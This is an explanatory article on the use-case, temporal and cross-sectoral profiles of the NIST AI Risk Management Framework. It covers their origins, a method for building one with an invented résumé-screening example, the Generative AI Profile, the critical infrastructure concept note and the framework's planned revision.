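# Profiles in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework: use-case, temporal and cross-sectoral

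## Why did NIST make profiles the way to adapt its AI framework?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement and technical standards. It writes guidance for industry but does not regulate it. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a guide to finding, assessing and reducing the risks of AI systems for organisations that build, buy or run them. Congress had ordered the work in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The provision, now in title 15 of the U.S. Code, gave NIST's director two years from 1 January 2021 to work on a voluntary framework with other public and private bodies.

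The AI RMF is voluntary, and NIST did not write it for a particular industry. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes the framework as "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", so a hospital, a bank and a housing authority all start from the same text.

The main part of that text is the Core, a list of outcomes that an organisation should aim for, grouped under four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture; Map covers the setting in which a system will work and the risks that come with it; Measure covers testing and tracking; Manage covers what the organisation does about the risks. The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is a numbered outcome, usually one sentence long. MEASURE 2.11, for instance, is that fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented". It includes no metric, threshold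 or list of groups to compare.

A profile applies the Core to a particular setting, point in time, technology or shared activity. NIST collects such material on the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center (AIRC), a website it opened in March 2023. The site also hosts the framework, which NIST is now revising, and its companion Playbook, which suggests actions for achieving the outcomes in the Core.

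### A structure from cybersecurity

NIST had already used profiles in its Cybersecurity Framework and its Privacy Framework, which are both voluntary catalogues of outcomes. It first asked the public for ideas about an AI framework in July 2021, before it had drafted any of it, through a notice in the Federal Register (2021), the US government's official journal. NIST invited people to name existing models that would work and offered its own two frameworks as examples, mentioning that they had profiles for "current and desired approaches" and tiers for the degree of implementation.

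The same notice listed eight attributes that NIST wanted the framework to have. Two of them, common definitions across all sectors and adaptability to many kinds of organisation, technology and use, are hard to satisfy together. Guidance that applies to every sector tends to be too general to help with a specific problem, while guidance detailed enough for hospitals is of little use to a bank. NIST also ruled out resolving this tension with "a set of one-size-fits-all requirements". It wanted a catalogue of outcomes instead, and repeated the phrase in its concept paper five months later.

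It was reasonable to ask at the time whether a structure from cybersecurity would suit AI. Stanford's *Response to "Request for Information"* pointed out that NIST's earlier frameworks had mostly dealt with a single kind of digital risk, whereas Congress had in effect asked for a framework for digital risks generally. On that view, the AI framework would need more adapting through profiles than the cybersecurity framework had, because AI is used in settings that differ more from one another.

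NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* of 13 December 2021 proposed three components, the Core, Profiles and Implementation Tiers, and described this structure as similar to that of the two older frameworks. The Core would be the full list of activities and outcomes. Profiles would let users select those that best fitted their values, mission, business needs and risks, and could contain technical or non-technical guidance for specific uses. Implementation Tiers would help an organisation judge and explain whether its processes and resources were sufficient, including whether it had the right engineering tools and enough engineers with AI expertise.

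It was also very much a sketch. The paper's table of example outcomes had a column for subcategories, and the column was empty.

### How the tiers disappeared

*Comments on NIST AI RMF RFI* (2021), a response to the July 2021 notice, offered some outside support for a graded scale by suggesting that NIST consider "Maturity Model-like" criteria. A maturity model ranks an organisation's processes from improvised to well-managed, which is close to what tiers do.

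NIST nevertheless dropped the tiers from its first full draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), dated 17 March. In a note to reviewers, NIST wrote that it might add them later if stakeholders thought them helpful, but it gave no reason for leaving them out.

The public comments contain two possible reasons, though not NIST's own. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), researchers affiliated with UC Berkeley, wrote that tiers would not have great value for many users and that leaving them out might prevent confusion with the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act. The worry about confusion is reasonable, because the EU's tiers sort AI systems by risk, while NIST's would have graded how organisations manage it. But the letter is dated 28 April, six weeks after the draft, so it cannot explain why NIST removed the tiers. It may have helped keep them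 out of the second draft and version 1.0.

Tiers would have let an organisation place itself on a scale that others also used. Without them, the AI RMF relies mainly on profiles to show how far along an organisation is, by comparing its present state with a target it sets itself.

NIST had already included that comparison in the March draft, where it wrote that a profile may state an "as is" and a "target" state of an organisation's AI risk management. The section on profiles was only one short paragraph and a note that NIST would develop profiles with the community in later drafts. NIST asked people to send in their own profiles, which it said would show how useful the framework was and probably lead to improvements in it. So NIST wanted profiles partly to test whether organisations such as a hiring firm or a hospital could turn the Core's outcomes into something workable.

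### Two kinds of profile, then three

In the second draft of the *AI Risk Management Framework*, dated 18 August 2022, NIST replaced the short paragraph on profiles with a full section. The section distinguished use-case profiles, such as those for hiring or fair housing, from temporal profiles, which describe either the current or the desired state of an organisation's AI risk management. It prescribed no template for either type and still did not mention cross-sectoral profiles.

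The August draft also shows that NIST expected outside contributors to do much of the writing. In its plans for the AIRC, NIST wrote that contributed guidance "will constitute the bulk of the Resource Center content", and it listed profiles first among the possible contributions. Contributions only had to be publicly available on the internet, and free of charge if they came from a for-profit company.

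People evidently still needed to have the idea explained. At NIST's third workshop on the framework, on 18 October 2022, one session bore the title "Exactly What Is An AI RMF Profile?" The speaker was Cherilyn Pascoe, who led NIST's Cybersecurity Framework programme. Pascoe (2022), in *Exactly What Is An AI RMF Profile?*, gave the two definitions from the August draft and then turned to cybersecurity for examples, since AI had none to show. She presented three:

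- a NIST profile for positioning, navigation and timing, the services that satellites such as GPS provide and that phone networks and power companies depend on
- a NIST profile for the smart grid, meaning electricity networks with digital controls
- a profile for the financial sector from the Cyber Risk Institute, a body outside NIST

These three are good precedents for part of what NIST wanted, because they show that a general catalogue can be fitted to a particular industry or service. The financial one also shows that outsiders will sometimes do the fitting. They are weaker evidence that the method carries over to AI, for the reason given in the Stanford response. All three deal with the security of computer systems, but a profile for AI in hiring also has to deal with discrimination.

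Cross-sectoral profiles first appeared after this workshop, in version 1.0 of January 2023. NIST said they cover the risks of models or applications found across many uses or sectors, and business activities that many sectors share. Its examples were large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), cloud-based services and acquisition. NIST gave no reason in version 1.0 for adding them.

In their April letter, Barrett and colleagues objected that the draft referred to an AI system's "intended purpose" or "use" in the singular. A model such as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, can be used in many products, and anyone who examines only one intended use will miss risks and benefits in the others. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks from technology, also raised the risk management of general-purpose AI in its comments on the March draft. The second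 draft still used the singular nouns, so the Berkeley group repeated its objection that September in UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022).

To meet this objection, the Berkeley researchers asked NIST to write "uses" and "purposes" in the plural, or to add notes to the same effect, and to have organisations look for beneficial uses beyond the intended ones. In the Core, the first outcome under Map began with "Intended purpose" in March 2022 and begins with "Intended purposes, potentially beneficial uses" in version 1.0. The objection is also a fairly good argument for cross-sectoral profiles, since a profile for one use is poorly suited to a model with hundreds of uses. However, NIST did not draw that connection in version 1.0, and the researchers' proposal did not ask for a new kind of profile.

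### One vocabulary, with the detail to follow

NIST did not compare profiles with an alternative, such as a separate framework for each sector, in any of its passages on them. Readers have to infer its reasons for using profiles from the aims it set out in 2021 and the limits it placed on the Core.

The first argument for profiles is that they keep a common language across sectors. If a hospital and its software supplier both work from the Core, each knows what the other means by MEASURE 2.11, and a regulator or customer can follow their discussion. Separate frameworks for health, finance and housing would have lost that common language, and each would have needed its own drafting process. For the Core alone, NIST issued a request for information, a concept paper and two drafts, and held three workshops.

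Many of the answers also depend on the setting. A company that ranks job applicants with AI and a landlord that screens tenants with it should both evaluate fairness under MEASURE 2.11. But they are subject to different laws and hold different data about people, and a wrong decision harms the person in a different way. NIST noted that standards of fairness can change with the application. The writer of a profile can include the relevant law and choose a method, while the Core stays neutral on both. NIST wanted that neutrality because it intended the framework to work under any country's legal system.

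NIST declined to set a risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is willing to bear, reasoning that it depends on the context and the use. Several subcategories nonetheless rely on it. Under MEASURE 2.6, the risk that remains in a system should not exceed the risk tolerance, and under MAP 1.5, the organisation determines its own tolerances. A company willing to take large risks can therefore meet MEASURE 2.6 with a system that a more cautious company would withdraw. Organisations in a sector could use a shared profile to agree on a firmer limit.

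Because NIST left adaptation to profiles, the AI RMF gives little specific direction until somebody writes them. Version 1.0 named possible profiles but included no finished one. Barrett and colleagues had already written of the March draft that the Core was not specific enough for various use cases and needed more detail to be practical for a wide variety of users. NIST then made the Core longer, and the Playbook helps, but it is as general about sectors as the Core is. NIST partly conceded the point in version 1.0, writing that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" where people have not resolved what level of risk is tolerable.

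Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade raised an objection besides delay in a margin comment on the August 2022 draft. He doubted that profiles would help much even once they existed, because organisations differ so much in needs, goals and maturity, "even within similar functions and roles". He would have preferred a few case studies. He seems partly right. Two hospitals can differ more in their competence with AI than a hospital and a bank do, and a profile for hospitals cannot fix that. But hospitals do have patients, laws and many products in common, and a profile can offer a good deal of useful detail about those.

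NIST ended up asking for both profiles and case studies. Each has its own entry in the Roadmap, a list of priorities that accompanies version 1.0. NIST called profiles "a primary method for organizations to share real-life examples" of putting the framework into practice, and encouraged organisations and individuals to produce them, jointly or on their own. NIST's own involvement in the Roadmap's work would depend partly on resources.

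The Roadmap's idea of a profile differs slightly from the one in version 1.0, where a profile mainly helps an organisation decide how to manage risk. In the Roadmap, it is a report from organisations that have already done so. The organisations best placed to write the first profiles were therefore those that already had experience of managing AI risk without a profile to guide them.

The vagueness also matters more than it did in 2023. *Incentives or Obligations?*, which Fryc wrote for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes how US state legislatures have begun to point AI developers and deployers to voluntary frameworks, including the AI RMF. A company that follows the framework only for its own benefit can interpret MEASURE 2.11 loosely. But if it has to show a state that it followed the framework, it needs to know what counts as following it, and the Core doesn't specify that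 for most of the 72 subcategories.

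## What are the three kinds of profile, and how is one built?

NIST devotes little more than a page of AI RMF 1.0 to profiles. The *AI RMF Profiles* page on NIST's AIRC website still has the same text, so the January 2023 definitions are the ones to use until NIST finishes its revision.

A use-case profile applies the Core to a specific setting, such as hiring or fair housing. Its content depends on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources, so two employers under the same hiring law could reasonably write different hiring profiles.

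A temporal profile is either a Current Profile, which records the outcomes an organisation achieves now and the related risks, or a Target Profile, which sets out the outcomes the organisation needs to reach its goals. Either kind can also describe a sector, an industry or a single application.

Cross-sectoral profiles cover technologies and activities that many sectors share, such as large language models or acquisition. NIST's Generative AI Profile, which covers systems that produce text, images and other content, is one example.

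The three kinds overlap. Temporal profiles are defined by time and the other two by subject matter, so a hiring profile can also be a Current Profile (how an employer screens applicants today) or a Target Profile (how it wants to screen them). The distinction between use-case and cross-sectoral profiles is also unclear. Hospitals, banks and shops all hire people, so hiring fits NIST's description of a business process common across sectors about as well as it fits a "specific setting". In slides introducing version 1.0, NIST gave the use-case definition as the definition of profiles in general and listed all three kinds beneath it. It is probably best to treat the names as labels and accept that a profile can have more than one.

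### Guidance for many organisations, or the record of one

The AI RMF has no separate names for profiles written for many organizations and profiles an organization writes for itself, though this distinction matters more in practice. For example, a trade association might publish a hiring profile for thousands of employers, and one of those employers might write an internal hiring profile about its own tools.

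In cybersecurity, NIST (2024) gave shared profiles and single-organisation profiles separate names in version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework. A Community Profile is a baseline of outcomes for organisations with shared interests, such as the companies in one sector or the users of one technology. An Organizational Profile describes a single organisation's current position, its target, or both. Pascoe, Snyder and Scarfone (2024), in *NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, a draft guide to writing Community Profiles, add that organisations generally do not share their Organizational Profiles with the public.

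An organisation can copy a Community Profile, change the priorities, add its own outcomes and use the result as its Target Profile. It cannot get a Current Profile this way, because only the organisation can find out what it is doing now.

NIST's definitions for AI fit this distinction badly. The definition of a use-case profile refers to the risk tolerance of "the Framework user", which suits an internal record kept by one organisation. But a hiring profile written for thousands of employers can't reflect a single user's risk tolerance. NIST's more recent work is clearly guidance for many organisations. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will point operators towards practices to consider, but a power company that wants to know its gaps will still have to write its own Current Profile.

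### From scope to action plan

In AI RMF 1.0, NIST explains how to use Current and Target Profiles but says very little about how to write them. Two other documents help with that. One is the *NIST AI RMF Profile Template* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET consulted government agencies, an international organisation and outside researchers, and took part of the layout from cybersecurity profiles and a Defense Department guide to test plans. The other is NIST's (2024) quick-start guide to Organizational Profiles for cybersecurity.

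Together they give a method of seven steps:

1. Fix the scope. AI RMF 1.0 has no such step. In CSET's template, the writer describes the system, its key capabilities and the conditions in which people will use it, and may also state what the profile leaves out. The cybersecurity guide adds the reason for writing the profile and the people responsible for it.
2. Select and rank subcategories. In AI RMF 1.0, NIST lets users apply all the subcategories or only some, and bases profiles on requirements, risk tolerance and resources. The ranking comes from CSET, which suggests grades of low, medium or high for each role and stage of the system's life. In CSET's example, a system's operator gives high priority to monitoring it in production (MEASURE 2.4) and low priority to the rules for evaluations with human subjects (MEASURE 2.2).
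3. Record current outcomes. This is NIST's Current Profile. The cybersecurity guide supplies columns for practices, status and a rating.
4. Set target outcomes. This is NIST's Target Profile. The cybersecurity guide supplies columns for goals and for the priority of each outcome.
5. List the gaps. NIST states this step in AI RMF 1.0: users compare the two profiles and note where they differ.
6. Rank the gaps. NIST states this step too, but leaves the order to the user's needs and risk management processes.
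7. Write an action plan. In AI RMF 1.0, NIST mentions plans for closing the gaps and an estimate of the staff and funding they need. The cybersecurity guide adds an owner and a deadline for each action. CSET adds the names of those who can sign off tasks and accept risks.

In the cybersecurity guide, the organisation then carries out the plan, updates the profile and repeats the process as often as needed. CSET also recommends testing the profile with its users and deciding in advance when to revise it.

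Steps 3 and 4 need a good deal of detail to be useful. The cybersecurity guide includes one completed example row, on managing the configuration of computers. The current side lists the policy's version and date, a note that staff do not consistently follow the procedure for changes, and a rating of 3 out of 5 for the outcome. On the target side, every division has a plan, and software opens a ticket whenever a system's settings drift from the approved ones. A manager who reads both sides can see what to buy and whom to train, which an entry such as "partly achieved" would do little to show.

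Some evidence suggests that scope and authority deserve more attention than NIST's page on profiles gives them. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, had GPT-5.5 play four roles at a consumer lender, from senior executive to system owner. In each role, it applied the AI RMF to difficult cases involving either a conventional model that scores loan applications or a language-model assistant for the staff who assess them. The simulated staff could generally turn the framework into tasks for their own role, but had more trouble getting the results to someone with the authority to act on them. The framework also fitted the scoring model better than the assistant, whose risks depend heavily on how far staff rely on it.

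Language models wrote and scored all 120 responses, so the study is weak evidence about real lenders. It is still a reason to take seriously two entries in CSET's template: how people will actually use the system and who may accept a risk.

### An invented example: screening résumés

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to screen résumés. This example and its figures are invented. The profile's scope is recruiters' use of the tool for all vacancies in one country, and the employer selects four subcategories.

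| Subcategory | Current outcome | Target outcome | Priority | Action and resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.6, inventory of AI systems | The tool is on a general software list that does not mark AI systems | A list of all AI systems, with an owner for each | Low | IT department extends the list; 3 staff days, by month 4 |
| MAP 1.1, purposes, laws and settings | The file contains only the supplier's brochure; recruiters also use the scores to decide whom to interview first | A written account of every use, the users and the relevant hiring laws | Medium | HR and legal staff write it; 5 staff days, by month 1 |
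| MEASURE 2.11, fairness and bias | A single check: 30% of men and 20% of women pass, a ratio of 0.67 | A ratio of at least 0.80, with a check every quarter | High | Analyst and supplier find the cause, correct it and retest; 20 staff days and $15,000, by month 3 |
| MANAGE 4.1, monitoring after deployment | Recruiters never see rejected résumés, and applicants cannot appeal | A monitoring plan with appeals, human override and a rule for suspending the tool | High | Head of recruitment sets it up; 10 staff days, then 2 a month, by month 2 |

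The figures for MEASURE 2.11 come from 700 applications. The tool passed 120 of 400 men (30%) and 60 of 300 women (20%). Dividing 20 by 30 gives 0.67, which is 0.13 short of the employer's target of 0.80. If the rate for men stays at 30%, the tool has to pass 24% of women (0.80 × 30%) to meet the target. That is 72 of the 300 women, 12 more than it passed.

The employer chose both the ratio and the 0.80 threshold itself. MEASURE 2.11 sets no threshold, so an employer that measured a ratio of 0.67 every quarter and filed the result would achieve the Core outcome. This employer's pass rates count as a gap only because its own Target Profile sets a threshold.

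The employer also can't decide what to do from the ratio alone. The tool would reach 0.80 if it passed 100 men instead of 120, since 20% is 0.80 of 25%, but this wouldn't help any women. A lower pass mark for women would also raise the ratio but might be illegal discrimination. So the action is to find out why the tool rejects more women (perhaps it marks down career breaks), correct that with the supplier and test again. In the meantime, recruiters could read the rejected résumés themselves.

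Another problem with quarterly checks is that the numbers are small. If the 700 applications were a year's worth, an average quarter would bring 100 men and 75 women. If 30 men pass, the ratio is 0.67 with 15 women passing and 0.80 with 18, so three more women passing would turn a bad quarter into an acceptable one. The employer should look at the last four quarters together as well as the latest one.

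MEASURE 2.11 and MANAGE 4.1 have the highest priority because the tool may be harming applicants now. MAP 1.1 has the earliest deadline, however, because MEASURE 2.11 refers to fairness and bias "as identified in the MAP function", and the recruiters' undocumented use of the scores could be a second source of bias. NIST also expects most users to go through Map before Measure or Manage. The inventory can wait a few months because the employer already knows about this tool.

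### Can anyone compare two profiles?

NIST prescribes no template for AI profiles, to leave users flexibility. It also provides no scale for rating outcomes, having dropped the tiers it once proposed. Yet one benefit it lists is that users can compare their approaches with other approaches.

Profiles are hard to compare without a common form. Suppose a second employer uses the same screening tool, compares age groups instead of men and women, and records its fairness work as "medium". Nobody could tell from the two profiles which employer treats applicants better.

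Judging by NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a template would solve only part of the problem. NIST offers a spreadsheet for that framework's Organizational Profiles, but users may add or remove columns and rate their practices in words, numbers, percentages or colours. The framework's four Tiers, from Partial to Adaptive, are also optional. A rating of 3 out of 5 at one company therefore may not mean the same as a 3 at another.

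People outside NIST have meanwhile supplied scales for AI. Under *SCITUS* (2026), an adaptation of the AI RMF for Canada, organisations rank their gaps by multiplying impact, likelihood and detectability. The closest equivalent in the Core, MANAGE 1.2, prioritises risks by impact, likelihood and available resources or methods. An employer could easily get a different order from each, because a gap that takes few resources to fix moves up the list only under MANAGE 1.2.

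Maturity models are a more ambitious reply. Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Risk Management*, observed that NIST had not intended the AI RMF to show how far an organisation follows it, which is a problem for investors and customers as well as for the organisation. They turned the subcategories into 60 statements about what a company does, for instance that it regularly evaluates and documents bias. An evaluator judges each statement low, medium or high on three metrics:

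- coverage of the relevant subcategories
- robustness, meaning that the work is regular, systematic and properly resourced, which they drew from the tiers in NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks
- diversity of input from people inside and outside the company

Low counts as one point, medium as two and high as three. A total of 3 points gives a score of 1; 4 or 5 points give a 2; 6 or 7 give a 3; 8 give a 4; and 9 give a 5. The invented employer, with its single check, might get medium for coverage and low for the other two, which makes 4 points and a score of 2.

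The evaluator can then average the scores for each function. A company that scores high on Govern and low on the other functions may have policies that nobody carries out, and that pattern could be easy to miss in a plain list of gaps.

However, the model measures the process and not the result. If the employer tested every quarter with trained staff, a budget and outside advice, it could score a 5 for its fairness evaluations while the ratio stayed at 0.67. Dotan and colleagues chose this approach because fairness depends so much on context, and they acknowledged that it leaves room for ethics washing, where a company looks responsible without being so. They also expected evaluators to differ widely in what they accept as evidence, which is a problem for a scale meant partly for comparison.

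All Tech Is Human's *Responsible AI Governance Maturity Model* (2024) describes a hackathon at which 180 active participants tried out the model and submitted 54 evaluations. The organisers used the feedback to improve the model. But the hackathon was a poor test of whether two people would give the same company the same score, because participants could choose which company to evaluate, and some had internal information while others relied on public sources.

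In July 2024, IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, published a later edition, *A Flexible Maturity Model for AI Governance* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024), which kept the questionnaire and the scoring guidelines. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025) has since presented another maturity model for responsible AI. Each new model makes comparison easier only among the organisations that adopt it.

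There is also a good argument for leaving users free, part of which comes from Dotan and colleagues. Older maturity models often assume a single path to good practice. Microsoft's, for example, puts support from senior management at the last stage, whereas in small companies the founder typically starts the work. One start-up told Dotan and colleagues it worried that its lack of written policies would overshadow its actual practices. They therefore let companies progress in different orders. The technology journalist Woodie (2023) quoted a similar argument for the AI RMF as a whole, that both small organisations with minimal resources and large ones with a lot of money can apply it.

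A shared hiring profile should probably standardise a few measures, such as the pass rate for each group and the number of applicants it is based on, rather than a rating for whole organisations. Employers could still decide who does the work and in what order. They could then compare the results that matter most to applicants, even if the rest of their profiles were completely different. They would have to be willing to share those results with one another, though, and organisations mostly keep their cybersecurity profiles to themselves.

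## Which profiles has NIST written itself?

NIST has finished one profile for the AI RMF, on generative AI, and has started a second, on critical infrastructure. NIST also uses the word "profile" for documents that adapt its other frameworks, which can make the list look longer. It has not written a profile for hiring or fair housing, the two examples it used to explain use-case profiles.

### The Generative AI Profile

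NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* in July 2024 as NIST AI 600-1. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had directed the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, to produce a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The profile was voluntary guidance, so it could stay in use without the order, and NIST still listed it on the framework's web page in June 2026.

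NIST classified the profile as cross-sectoral because a hospital and a bank may both build on the same language model, and both have a problem if it confidently produces false statements.

NIST describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

1. CBRN Information or Capabilities: easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. Confabulation: false content that a model presents confidently, often called hallucination
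3. Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content: this includes encouragement of self-harm or crime
4. Data Privacy: leaks of personal data, or correct inferences about people from scattered sources
5. Environmental Impacts: mainly the energy and emissions of training and running models
6. Harmful Bias or Homogenization: worse results for some groups of people, or outputs that are too much alike
7. Human-AI Configuration: relying on a system too much, avoiding it for no good reason, or becoming emotionally attached to it
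8. Information Integrity: false or misleading content at scale, whether or not anyone intends it
9. Information Security: hacking with AI's help, and attacks on AI systems themselves
10. Intellectual Property: copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets
11. Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content: sexual images of children, for example, or of adults without their consent
12. Value Chain and Component Integration: data, models and software from suppliers that nobody has vetted properly

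NIST limited the list to risks for which it saw empirical evidence at the time and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. That was defensible in 2024, but it has dated the profile. On weapons, for example, NIST relied on research that covered only language models available before July 2024 and found they gave minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine. The profile also has no separate section on AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed separate guidelines on agent security as upcoming.

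### From a risk to an action

Most of the profile consists of tables of suggested actions. Each table covers one subcategory of the Core, and each action has an ID and tags for the risks it addresses. Below each table, NIST lists the kinds of work involved, such as AI development or procurement.

A law firm that wants to use a language model for legal research should worry about confabulation, because these models sometimes invent court cases. One action tagged Confabulation, MS-2.5-003, is to verify the sources and citations in a system's outputs before deployment and during later monitoring. "MS" stands for Measure, "2.5" for the subcategory and "003" for the third action under it. The outcome described in MEASURE 2.5 is that a system is shown to be valid and reliable, with its limitations documented. NIST assigns the work to domain experts and testers, so the firm would need lawyers to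 check the citations.

Suppose the lawyers check 200 citations and find that six refer to cases that do not exist, an error rate of 3%. (These figures are invented.) Under GV-1.3-002, the firm should set minimum thresholds for approving deployment, and under MG-3.2-009 it should retrain or withdraw a model that performs outside its limits. Both actions also have the Confabulation tag, so the firm can use the tags to get from a measurement to a decision. It still has to connect the three actions itself and choose its own threshold, because NIST does not give an acceptable error rate.

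Filtering by tag can miss relevant actions, though. Only 18 actions have the Confabulation tag, and none is under Map. MP-2.3-001, on comparing outputs with known facts, and MP-2.3-003, on fact-checking, would be very useful to the law firm, but NIST tagged them only with Information Integrity. The firm would do better to read the tables for every subcategory it has selected.

### 212 actions in no order

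The final text contains 212 actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. They cover 49 of the Core's 72 subcategories.

The list of actions is long, and NIST did not rank them, though they differ enormously in size. GV-4.2-001 is to write terms of use and terms of service. MS-2.11-002 is a programme of fairness testing, with field tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and custom metrics that the organisation develops with affected communities. Each counts as one action, and a small company that starts at the top of the list can't tell which actions matter most.

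NIST had already cut the list considerably from the more than 400 actions in its public draft of April 2024. In the final version, it adds that not every action applies to every organisation and that users may want to direct resources to the most severe and likely harms. This reply is fair up to a point, because a single ranking would probably be wrong for some organisations. A company that trains a model has different responsibilities from a hospital that buys a chatbot.

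But NIST could have sorted the actions by role, and mostly didn't. It lists the kinds of work for a whole subcategory, so actions for developers and buyers appear together. Under MEASURE 2.10, on privacy, one action is to check that the training data contains no duplicates, which the hospital cannot do. The action just above it is to ask users what they expect to know about the origin of content, which the hospital could easily do. MANAGE 1.2, the Core outcome on prioritising risks, is one of the 23 subcategories with no actions, for which NIST refers users to the AI RMF and its Playbook. The grades of low, medium and high that CSET suggests for each role would help here, and users could still change them.

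The gaps come partly from how NIST wrote the profile. It consulted a public working group that considered four subjects: governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure, and content provenance (records of where content came from and how people have changed it). Provenance is probably the main reason that 73 actions have the Information Integrity tag, more than for any other risk. Only four have the tag for environmental impacts. These counts are a poor guide to how serious each risk is. NIST wrote that future revisions would add subcategories, risks and actions, but the July 2024 text is still current.

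### A profile for critical infrastructure

NIST's second profile is at a much earlier stage. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page document that NIST released on 7 April, describes a profile mainly for operators of essential services. The profile should also help the companies that supply these operators with AI. The sectors covered include energy, water and transportation, according to *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

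Sheh and Stanley do not assign the profile to one of the three kinds. It looks cross-sectoral because it is for all critical infrastructure sectors, but it is also about a particular setting.

The concept note contains several requirements that matter more in a power station than in an office:

- deterministic behaviour, meaning that a system always responds in the same way to the same input
- graceful degradation, meaning that performance declines gradually and visibly when conditions get worse
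- fail-safe operation, meaning that a system that breaks down does so in a safe state

Operators also have old equipment, often spread over a large area, and the profile is meant to take account of that.

Sheh and Stanley want operators to be able to pass such requirements along the supply chain. For example, a water company that uses AI to set chlorine doses might require the system to return to a fixed dose within five seconds if a sensor fails, and to alert a member of staff. The software supplier can build and test that, and can tell the developer of the underlying model what it needs in turn. Neither could test a general request for "safe and reliable AI". The Generative AI Profile also covers suppliers, but largely through contracts, vendor assessments and monitoring, and it has no engineering requirements of this kind.

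Deterministic behaviour will be difficult to apply. The concept note's examples include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own, and agents built on language models often respond differently to the same situation. Engineers can put a deterministic controller around a less predictable system so that the system can only take permitted actions. The note's example of robots and vehicles with deterministic fail-safe controllers suggests this approach. If the finished profile doesn't specify which parts of a system have to be deterministic, operators and suppliers will have to negotiate this in each contract.

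NIST appears not to have published a draft by early December 2026. On the project page for its *Concept Note*, it invited operators and suppliers to join a community of interest, with a mailing list and a planned Slack channel. In the note, NIST asks for use cases, points of confusion and existing policies that need reinterpreting for AI. The note cites no Core subcategories, so operators cannot yet build their own profiles on it.

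### Profiles that adapt other frameworks

Two other NIST documents are easily mistaken for AI RMF profiles. One is the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), which NIST issued as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and classifies as a Community Profile of the Cybersecurity Framework. Its three parts cover securing an organisation's AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI.

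The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that the draft adds priorities for AI to version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework and does not replace any existing framework. The firm also thinks regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat the draft as a benchmark for whether a company took enough care. NIST held a workshop on the draft on 14 January 2026 and accepted comments until 30 January.

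NIST published the other document, SP 800-218A, in July 2024, also in response to Executive Order 14110. The document adapts the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's practices for writing software with fewer vulnerabilities, to developing generative AI and other large models.

An organisation may well need both these documents and an AI RMF profile. The employer in the résumé example could use the Cyber AI Profile to protect its screening tool from tampering, but would record the tool's pass rates for men and women under MEASURE 2.11 in its AI RMF profile. It shouldn't count work on one profile as progress on the other, since a secure tool can still reject too many women.

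### What the revision could do to profiles

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the AI RMF. In its March 2026 slides, NIST listed a revised framework among its upcoming work, without a date.

The instruction names the framework, not the Generative AI Profile, but the profile covers misinformation, climate change and diversity in more detail. Misinformation is part of its Information Integrity risk category. Climate change is closest to Environmental Impacts, where NIST discusses carbon emissions. The clearest references to diversity concern who takes part in risk management. MAP 1.2 includes "demographic diversity", and NIST also recommends diverse red teams. Harmful Bias or Homogenization overlaps with DEI too, but how far is debatable, because a tool that works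 badly for one group of people is inaccurate for them and may break discrimination law, and these are problems even for people who oppose diversity programmes.

Of the profile's 212 actions, 118 are tagged with at least one of these three risks. NIST would not necessarily have to delete them all, since many concern provenance or testing and would be just as useful with another tag. For example, MG-2.2-002, on documenting the sources of training data, is tagged only with Information Integrity, but a company would also want those records for copyright disputes.

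If NIST rewords a subcategory of the Core, existing profiles' references to it still work, but their actions may no longer match it. If MAP 1.2 lost its reference to demographic diversity, for instance, MP-1.2-001 would still suggest teams that reflect a range of demographic groups. If NIST deletes a subcategory, its actions no longer belong to any outcome. Deleting MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact, would leave four actions without an outcome, including one that is about physical safety rather than the climate.

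Renumbering would be worse, because people might not notice it. If NIST deleted MEASURE 2.12 and renumbered MEASURE 2.13 as 2.12, every old reference to 2.12 would point to the outcome on whether an organisation's tests and metrics are effective. NIST avoided this problem in version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework by leaving gaps in the numbering, and it would be sensible to do so again.

Organisations can protect their own profiles against changes to the AI RMF by recording its version next to each subcategory. They can also keep an outcome that NIST removes. For example, an employer would still have to obey discrimination law if NIST removed MEASURE 2.11.

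### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

NIST may also have to rename the framework. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for the privacy association IAPP.

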